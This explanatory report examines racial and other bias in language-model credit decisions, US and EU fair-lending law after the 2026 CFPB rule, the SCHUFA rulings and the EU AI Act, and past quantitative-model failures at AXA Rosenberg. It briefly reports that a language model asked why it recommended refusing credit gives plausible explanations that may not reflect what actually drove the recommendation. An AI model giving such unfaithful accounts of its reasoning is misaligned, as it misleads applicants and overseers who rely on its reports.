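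Someone also has to know that the sentence is needed. When a bank buys a tool, the supplier usually writes the prompt, and the bank may never see it. If a loan officer pastes a file into a general-purpose chatbot, the prompt may not include the sentence unless the officer types it.

The measured bias can change over time. Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the same prompt in July 2024, three months after the first run. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.44. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or the answers had varied by chance. Over longer periods, the bias can also change direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on job applications, not loans, and found that OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, with no gap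 in 2026. An instruction that offsets the bias of one version could therefore be useless for the next, or create bias in the opposite direction.

Priest found something similar with a different remedy, which was to have complaints rewritten in one standard style before the decision. This removed roughly 90% of the gaps by education and social class in GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system. Any such fix needs a new paired test on every model it is used with, and again after every update.

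### Who is in a position to act

The bias in these experiments comes from the model, not from any lender, and a lender that rents the model can't remove it. But the lender can find it for very little money. Each prompt in the mortgage experiment was perhaps 250 to 300 tokens long, so all 6,000 together used about as much text as Microsoft's AgenticRAG tool processes on 15 FinanceBench questions. The lender also has its own prompt and its own applicants, which the developer lacks.

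The developer could run a general test before each release and publish the results, which would save thousands of customers from repeating the work. The test would still miss gaps that appear only with a particular lender's prompt, as Command R's reversal shows. A tool supplier, which operates between the developer and the lender, often controls the prompt and knows when the underlying model changes. If it doesn't tell the lender about a change, the lender won't know that its last test is out of date.

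The lender mainly lacks a reason to look for the gap. It loses some profit when it turns away people who would have repaid, but, as in case B, it never sees those losses. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the country and on how it arose. As a matter of responsibility, though, a lender that uses such a tool without running a paired test has little excuse for not knowing about the gap.

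## The Earnest settlement and the change in US lending law

In the United States, whether a racial gap in lending is unlawful depends largely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. Two of the Act's requirements matter for automated tools. Lenders may not discriminate on any of these grounds, and they must give anyone they refuse the specific reasons. Both requirements cover business and consumer loans. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces.

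For almost fifty years, Regulation B treated the ban on discrimination as covering unintended effects too. The CFPB reversed that position in April 2026. The 2025 Earnest settlement shows what enforcement looked like under the older view.

### What Massachusetts alleged

Earnest Operations makes and refinances private student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it lends (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

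The software was a scoring model, not a language model. At first, Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights for refinancing loans themselves. Applicants could go through up to three stages, and the first two included "knockout rules" that automatically refused anyone who missed a threshold. Earnest then used the model's score as a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate.

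The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, objects to two of the things the software considered. Until September 2017, the refinancing score included the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. An applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, though the document gives no figure for the gap. (A college can also act as a proxy for race in a language model, as Cook and Kazinnik found with Howard University.)

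The other was a knockout rule on immigration status. Until June 2023, if applicants didn't have at least a green card, Earnest refused them before they had submitted a full application, so it never considered whether they could repay.

Underwriters made some of the questionable decisions themselves. Until 2018 they could override the model without the senior approval that a written policy required. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model could have reproduced any bias in those decisions.

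Earnest also allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Nor did it test the effect of individual inputs or check the underwriters' decisions. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received any.

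This last group of allegations matters most for language models. The Attorney General treated the failure to test for disparities as an unfair practice in its own right under the state's consumer protection law.

### What Earnest has to do

The $2.5 million went to the state, and the Attorney General decides how to use it. Some of the money may go to borrowers, but the settlement doesn't require that. The settlement also releases Earnest's officers and employees from the state's civil claims over the same conduct.

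Most of the settlement consists of duties for the future. Earnest must:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions;
- test every underwriting model for fair lending each year, and again after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
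- document every algorithmic decision and keep the records for four years;
- adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and a way to check every reason on every refusal notice;
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and the immigration knockout rule.

It must also review its own compliance, report the results to the Attorney General and then send further reports every year for three years.

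The settlement binds only Earnest, but its definition of an AI model is broad enough to include a language model that makes underwriting decisions. Most of the duties, including the yearly tests and the retests after updates, would be easy to apply to such a model.

Two of the duties would be much harder to meet with a language model. A lender that rents a model can't list the model's training data or parameters, because the developer doesn't disclose them. A language model also isn't interpretable in the way a scorecard is, where an employee can look up how many points an applicant lost because of their college. To comply, a lender could use the language model only to extract facts from documents and leave the decision to a scorecard. This would make the decision traceable, but the model could still misread the documents.

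### The duty to give reasons

After refusing credit, a lender sends the applicant a statement of reasons called an adverse action notice. The reasons must be specific to the applicant. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score, as Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) explains.

At Earnest, employees who manually refused an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models used. If the true reason was missing, the employee chose another one. An applicant whose score fell below the cutoff because of their college might therefore have received a letter listing a different reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, the file went to an employee who could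 not see why the lending model had refused the applicant.

If a lender asks a language model why it recommended refusing credit, the model will nearly always produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation.

Accurate notices would help the applicant in case B, whom the bank refused because its tool retrieved another person's default. If the bank gives the default as its reason, an applicant who has never defaulted knows that something is wrong. Notices are much less useful against group bias. A lender might truthfully tell a Black applicant that her debts are too high, and she could not know that it had approved white applicants with the same debts.

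The CFPB published two circulars on how the duty applies to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders using complex models still have to give specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately describe the decision (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). Some industry lawyers objected, including Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), who argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it.

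Lenders can no longer treat either circular as current guidance. The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on May 12, 2025, according to a note on the National Consumer Law Center's copy. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The CFPB's website marks its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) as archived, which is not the same as a formal withdrawal.

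National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. The number and content closely match those of circular 2022-03, so the article may have the year wrong.

Lenders must still give specific reasons even though the CFPB has withdrawn its circulars. The Act itself imposes this duty, so withdrawing guidance can't remove it, and the 2026 rule didn't change Regulation B's section on notices. Lenders now have more room to argue about how much detail is enough, but they can't easily pass the duty to a supplier. Federal Financial Analytics (2022) noted that lenders are responsible for these notices even when a third party provides the underwriting model.

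### The April 2026 rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", doesn't depend on intent.

Under the old official commentary, a lending practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet as well with less disparity between groups.

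The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted this test and added that it does not apply under the Act. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Neutral criteria are now a violation only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that used postcodes to avoid Black borrowers would still break the law, but a lender that used them because they predicted default would not, even if the effect on Black borrowers was the same.

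The change followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it without substantive changes.

Many opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision, so a law limited to intent would miss much of the discrimination that models cause. The CFPB answered that the Act still covers proxies and pretexts. It also said that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and lenders and hinder the use of AI to expand credit, and that any gap in protection was Congress's choice.

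### Does the Act cover unintended effects?

The Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed characteristics. The legal dispute is over whether those words cover disparate impact. In 2015, in a case known as *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court considered the same question for the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and home lending. It held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the person acting, and if that reading fits the law's purpose.

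The Fair Housing Act passes this test. It forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase that describes a result. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable words and that Congress therefore banned only disparate treatment.

The main difficulty for the CFPB is another section of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans and is worded much like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Section 805 bans discrimination without mentioning results, yet the Supreme Court held in the same case that it covers disparate impact.

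The CFPB replies that section 805 also contains an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race. This exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, which suggests that Congress had disparate impact in mind. The exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differ in that they allow a lender, for instance, to ask about marital status in some circumstances, which might otherwise count as disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable but rather weak, and the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote section 805.

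Critics also point to the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB responds that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, with reckless disregard for the law at the lower end.

The critics' best evidence is a 1976 Senate report on the Act, which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The report cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB accepts that the report supports the critics but gives the Act's text priority. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for borrowers, replies that the Act's text also supports the critics, because *Griggs* used the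 phrase "on the basis of" when it discussed disparate impact. The group also finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the Act for fifty years. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase proves little.

Precedent doesn't settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Two others have found that it does, with little discussion of the Act's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those rulings on other grounds.

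The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider race when setting their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. Opponents objected that the proposal gave no example of a lender doing this.

The critics clearly have the stronger argument on the history, but the text is a closer question. The CFPB's reading doesn't bind the courts, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

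Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in the federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, it also challenges the rule's limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. (The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs in this case, so it has a direct stake in the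 argument.)

### The laws that remain

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and other loans secured on a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. For this reason, even LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the CFPB's rule, warns lenders not to overstate the rule's practical effect.

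States provide the remaining protection against unintended discrimination in car loans, credit cards, student loans and most business loans. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026.

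State officials in Michigan, New York, California, Colorado and elsewhere have also proposed laws or issued guidance on AI in lending. National Mortgage Professional found that these mostly restate lenders' existing duties and add few new ones.

A state could still bring much of the Earnest case. Massachusetts based part of its claim about the Cohort Default Rate on a violation of the federal Act, and that part would now be harder to bring. But it also alleged that using the rate was unfair and deceptive under the state's own consumer protection law. The claim about missing tests also rested on state law, and the claim about inaccurate notices rested on a federal duty that the rule doesn't affect.

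The immigration rule is harder to judge, because the state argued that it risked a disparate outcome by national origin. In January 2026 the CFPB and the Justice Department also withdrew a 2023 statement that warned lenders about such policies. Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers* notes that the withdrawal itself did not change the Act or Regulation B.

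### A lender before and after the rule

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read car-loan applications, bank statements and letters, and follows its recommendations. The model does not receive the applicants' race, and nobody intends it to discriminate. The lender approves 1,600 of 2,000 white applicants and 1,400 of 2,000 Black applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. It then reruns the applications with names and addresses removed. The model now recommends approving 1,590 white and 1,560 Black applicants, and it predicts the outcomes of past loans just as accurately as before.

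Before July 2026, the lender would probably have lost a disparate-impact case. The approval rates were 80% and 70%, a 10-point gap. The lender had a legitimate need to assess risk, but it could have met that need equally well by removing names and addresses, which would have cut the gap to 1.5 points. Adding an instruction to avoid bias might also have counted as a fairer alternative if it worked on the lender's own applications. If no alternative had been as accurate, the lender might well have won despite the gap.

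Under the new rule, the same applicants have no federal claim unless they can show that the lender intended the result. Without that proof, they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or sue under a state law that covers disparate impact. If the loan were a mortgage, they could still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

They might also argue that the case involves disparate treatment. If a loan officer read two identical files and refused the one with a Black applicant's name, that would look like different treatment because of race. A paired test can show that a language model does the same thing. The lender would answer that running every file through the same tool is a neutral policy, and that software has no intentions. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical disparities alone can't prove disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts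 when it finalised the rule.

The lender's position would be worse if the model's input stated the applicant's race, because Regulation B still forbids credit-scoring systems to use race as a variable for any purpose. The input could include race by accident, since mortgage lenders collect it for government monitoring and a tool that reads the whole file might read that field too.

Finally, a lender might find the 10-point gap and keep using the tool. Knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it, so the lender may still be within the new rule, but its test results would help an applicant argue that the lender intended the effect. A lender that never tests creates no such evidence, so the rule makes it somewhat safer not to test if the lender considers only the federal Act. Most large lenders have to consider other laws too, because they also make mortgages or operate in states such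 as Massachusetts, where the failure to test was one of the allegations against Earnest.

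## The SCHUFA ruling and credit scoring under European law

In the United States, the duty to give reasons falls on the lender, while in the European Union comparable rights come mainly from data protection law, which applies to any company that decides how to use someone's personal data. That can include a credit agency that never lends money, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A second ruling, in 2025, set out what a refused applicant can demand to know. Both cases concern conventional scoring, so they apply to language models only by analogy. The EU's AI Act will add duties for lenders and their suppliers in December 2027.

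### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

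The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

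- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person.
- It must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

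A credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would lack the information it needed to explain it.

Article 22 works as a prohibition, so OQ did not have to invoke it. An agency may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was a valid authorisation, because that law regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, and did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law or that OQ should have received the loan. Its ruling came more than five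 years after her complaint.

Even so, the ruling makes it much harder for an agency to argue that only its customers are responsible for lending decisions. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender", so the bank must still comply too.

Under the ruling, a credit agency's duties depend on how lenders use its scores. If one bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, while another treats the same score as one factor among many, the agency makes an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. This is awkward because the agency may be unable to tell how each bank uses the score without asking.

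### Would a language model's assessment count?

A language model might read an applicant's bank statements and write half a page that ends with "weak repayment capacity, recommend refusal". This text isn't a "probability value", the term used in the Court's answer, but little in the Court's reasoning depends on the output being a number. The text is an automated evaluation of the applicant's economic situation, and it can settle the outcome just as a score can. If the bank nearly always follows such recommendations, a court would probably treat them as decisions. The ruling would be harder to apply to a neutral summary of the bank statements.

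The Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Suppose loan officers refuse 194 of the 200 applicants who received a negative assessment. That is 97%, which sounds like "almost all cases", but the officers may have read the files themselves and agreed with a good model. The bank can check by giving the same 200 files, without the assessments, to other officers. If they refuse about 190, the first group was probably exercising its own judgement. If they refuse only 130, the assessments in effect determined many of the first group's decisions.

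It is less clear who would be accountable for the assessment. SCHUFA was a controller, the GDPR's term for a company that decides why and how to process personal data. A tool supplier that only runs a bank's files through its software, on the bank's instructions, is normally a processor, and the Article 22 duties then stay with the bank. The same usually applies to the developer of a model that the bank rents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score, but the ruling most clearly covers those that, like SCHUFA, assess people for their own business.

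A bank that runs its own tool could also argue that the assessment is only a preparatory step. The Court rejected that argument for SCHUFA partly because three parties were involved, and the applicant might have been unable to enforce their rights against either SCHUFA or the bank. That risk is smaller when only a bank and an applicant are involved. The applicant would reply that the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, and that otherwise any bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the tool's assessment.

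### What the applicant can find out

When Article 22 applies, the person can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court.

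The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the purpose is to let people contest the decision. For profiling like this, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

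An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including its formula and a year's worth of other scores, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court held that a company that objects because the material may contain trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Under this ruling, a company could no longer simply refuse access, as happened to OQ.

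For a language model, the difficulty lies in the words "actually applied". Nobody can state in a few sentences how such a model got from a bank statement to a recommendation, and the model's own account of its reasons is unreliable. But the lender can measure how the recommendation changes when the data change. In case B, where the tool retrieved another person's default, the bank could run the refused file 20 times and then repeat this with one change at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

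| Change to the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Income €300 a month higher | 17 |
| Existing debts halved | 15 |
| Record of default removed | 2 |

The bank can then truthfully say that it would probably have made the loan without the default, so the applicant knows what to dispute. Repeating the runs averages out the randomness in the model's answers, and 80 runs cost very little.

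This method describes what the tool really does, but it has limits. The bank chooses which changes to try, so it won't discover that the applicant's name mattered unless it tests other names. The bank also needs the version of the model that made the original assessment, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time the applicant asks. And a court might expect more from a language model than from a conventional score.

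Trade secrets are a harder problem for a bank that uses another company's model, because it can't give a court information that only the developer has. The gap in legal protection that the Court closed between banks and credit agencies could reappear between banks and model developers.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so a company that a bank wrongly refuses credit has no claim under either law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, also covers business loans.

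The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, achieve appropriate accuracy, and assess whether the system complies before releasing it.

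The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant. A lender must assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights before using it for credit assessment.

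In case B, if the tool matched people by name alone, that would suggest the provider had failed. If the instructions told the bank to include dates of birth and it didn't, the bank, as deployer, would have failed. Authorities can fine either up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives the applicant no compensation.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applicants would meet the last condition. It would take on all the provider's duties, even though it knows little about how the developer trained the model.

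The original provider normally has to cooperate and share information. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that this obligation does not apply if the provider explicitly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the provider's terms of use could therefore leave the bank without the documents it needs to meet its duties.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a refused applicant the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the system's output, so the bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision. The credit agency or tool supplier owes this explanation only if it is also the deployer that made the decision.

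### Which lending tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets the AI Act's credit category. The guidelines aren't binding, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are likely to follow the Commission. Under the draft, a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's scoring system counts even if another company makes the lending decision, which matches the result in SCHUFA.

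The draft excludes systems that only set prices from the high-risk category, even when they use data from a credit assessment, but includes systems that both assess credit and set prices. Excluding pricing-only systems is hard to reconcile with the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, where the bias appeared more consistently in interest rates than in approvals. The draft also excludes systems used only for services it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing to buy securities.

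Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can also be exempt. The draft's most useful examples for language models concern public benefits, not credit. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about whether a particular applicant is eligible is high-risk. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, and a tool that summarises medical reports are both exempt if the official has to review the output.

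By analogy, a lender's tool that recommends refusal would be high-risk, while one that only retrieves credit records or summarises bank statements might be exempt. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a lender's tool may well do so. Exempting retrieval tools would be a poor result for case B, where the harm came from a retrieved fact. Summaries can also cause harm, since Lee and colleagues found that summaries of company reports often changed investment decisions. The exemption makes sense only if employees actually check the underlying documents.

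### What applies before December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending law, which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

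The timetable leaves it unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, but the chapter with the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers is delayed. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank would argue that no system can be high-risk until the classification rules apply. For now, applicants would do better to rely on other laws.

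Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Banks must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), and authorities have been able to enforce the transparency rules since 2 August. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin checks compliance with these rules, as banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* explains. BaFin also checks whether firms are building up their staff's knowledge of AI. The amendment softened this duty, so firms must take measures to support staff's learning but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. These requirements do little for someone refused by a tool that customers never see.

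The amendment also lets deployers, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A lender needs such data to check how real applicants from different groups have fared, but not to run a paired test, where it makes up the labels or names.

For consumer loans, the most useful new protection is probably the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can demand an explanation, state their own view and have a person review the decision. "Involves" is a much easier test to meet than the GDPR's "solely", so the consumer doesn't have to show that the lender drew strongly on the tool. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

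Banking supervisors have concerns about language models beyond wrong credit assessments. The European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) discusses the newest models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

### Case B in Europe

The applicant in case B first has to learn that a default was involved. EU consumer credit law helps, because a lender that refuses someone credit on the basis of a database search must tell them the result. Whom she turns to next depends on where the error arose.

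| What went wrong | Whom she can turn to | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's tool picked another person's record | The bank | A copy of her data, a correction, an explanation and a review by a person |
| A credit agency merged two people's files | The agency and the bank | A correction from the agency, then a review by the bank |
| The agency turned the wrong record into a score that the bank followed | The agency and the bank | The same, plus an explanation of the score and the chance to contest it with the agency |

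In the first situation, the bank might object that the record contains another person's data. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, if the bank wanted to withhold the record, it would have to submit it to the authority or a court. But the bank can confirm that the default isn't hers without revealing whose it is.

If the bank or agency refuses to cooperate, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR if she shows that a breach of the regulation caused her a loss. Her position is better than in an ordinary fault-based claim, because a controller must be able to show that it took care to keep data accurate and escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

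The amount at stake may still be too small to justify a lawsuit. If she borrows €10,000 elsewhere at 9% instead of 6%, the extra interest is about €300 in the first year. A complaint to the authority costs her nothing, although the OQ and CK cases suggest that getting an answer from a company that resists can take years.

The applicant can claim much less from the tool supplier. If the supplier acted only as the bank's processor, it is liable under the GDPR only if it breached a processor's own duties or departed from the bank's lawful instructions, though she may have a separate claim under EU product liability law. None of these remedies entitles her to the loan, and a bank that reviews the corrected file can still refuse her for another reason.

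## Investment advice from firms and from general-purpose chatbots

The lender decides whether to refuse a loan, but investors usually approve purchases themselves. Even good investment advice can lose money when markets fall, so a loss alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. Whether anyone is accountable for bad advice depends largely on whether it came from a regulated firm or directly from a chatbot.

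The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers in the United States, doesn't appear to have penalised any firm because a language model gave a client bad advice. But it has penalised firms over faulty investment models. The most useful precedents are its cases against AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, which both used conventional quantitative models.

### AXA Rosenberg

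AXA Rosenberg managed about $70 billion for institutional clients at the end of 2009. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm's model chose investments "largely without human interaction". One component estimated risks, including those shared by companies in the same industry or country. Another, the optimiser, weighed these risks against expected returns and recommended a portfolio.

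In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some risks arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. If an industry's risk was 4% and a company's specific risk was 20%, the optimiser would have read them as 0.04 and 20, so the industry risk would have counted for a hundredth of what it should have. Clients complained that their portfolios were too heavily exposed to certain industries, and the error had partly caused this overexposure. A language-model tool that loses the "in thousands" label on a table makes much the same mistake.

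An employee discovered the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had created the model, told staff to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it yet. In October he told the board that he knew of no significant mistakes. Meanwhile, the firm blamed market volatility for its poor results. It corrected the code between September and November 2009 but didn't tell the SEC until March 31, 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and clients found out two weeks after that.

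The error cost 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg and two affiliates agreed to repay all of it and pay a $25 million penalty. That September, the SEC (2011) announced that Rosenberg had personally paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Investors who had sued separately settled for another $65 million, though that settlement still needed a court's approval when Stempel (2011) reported it. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted wrongdoing in settling with the SEC.

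One senior executive who knew about the error was not charged. He had argued for telling the chief executive and was the first to offer to cooperate with the SEC. The SEC (2012) described the AXA Rosenberg cases as its first over errors in a quantitative model.

Most of the charges concerned the concealment. The SEC found that the advisers had breached their duty to clients by hiding the error and delaying the repair. It also faulted the affiliate that built the model for weak compliance procedures, because nobody had independently checked the programmers' work before the code went into use. A firm that disclosed such an error immediately would probably avoid the fraud charges, but it could still face a compliance charge.

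The compensation also covered losses from before the cover-up. Consultants estimated the losses for every month in which the error affected a portfolio, including the two years before anyone noticed it.

### Two Sigma

At Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager in New York, some employees could change the settings of live investment models without anyone's approval. Staff had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023.

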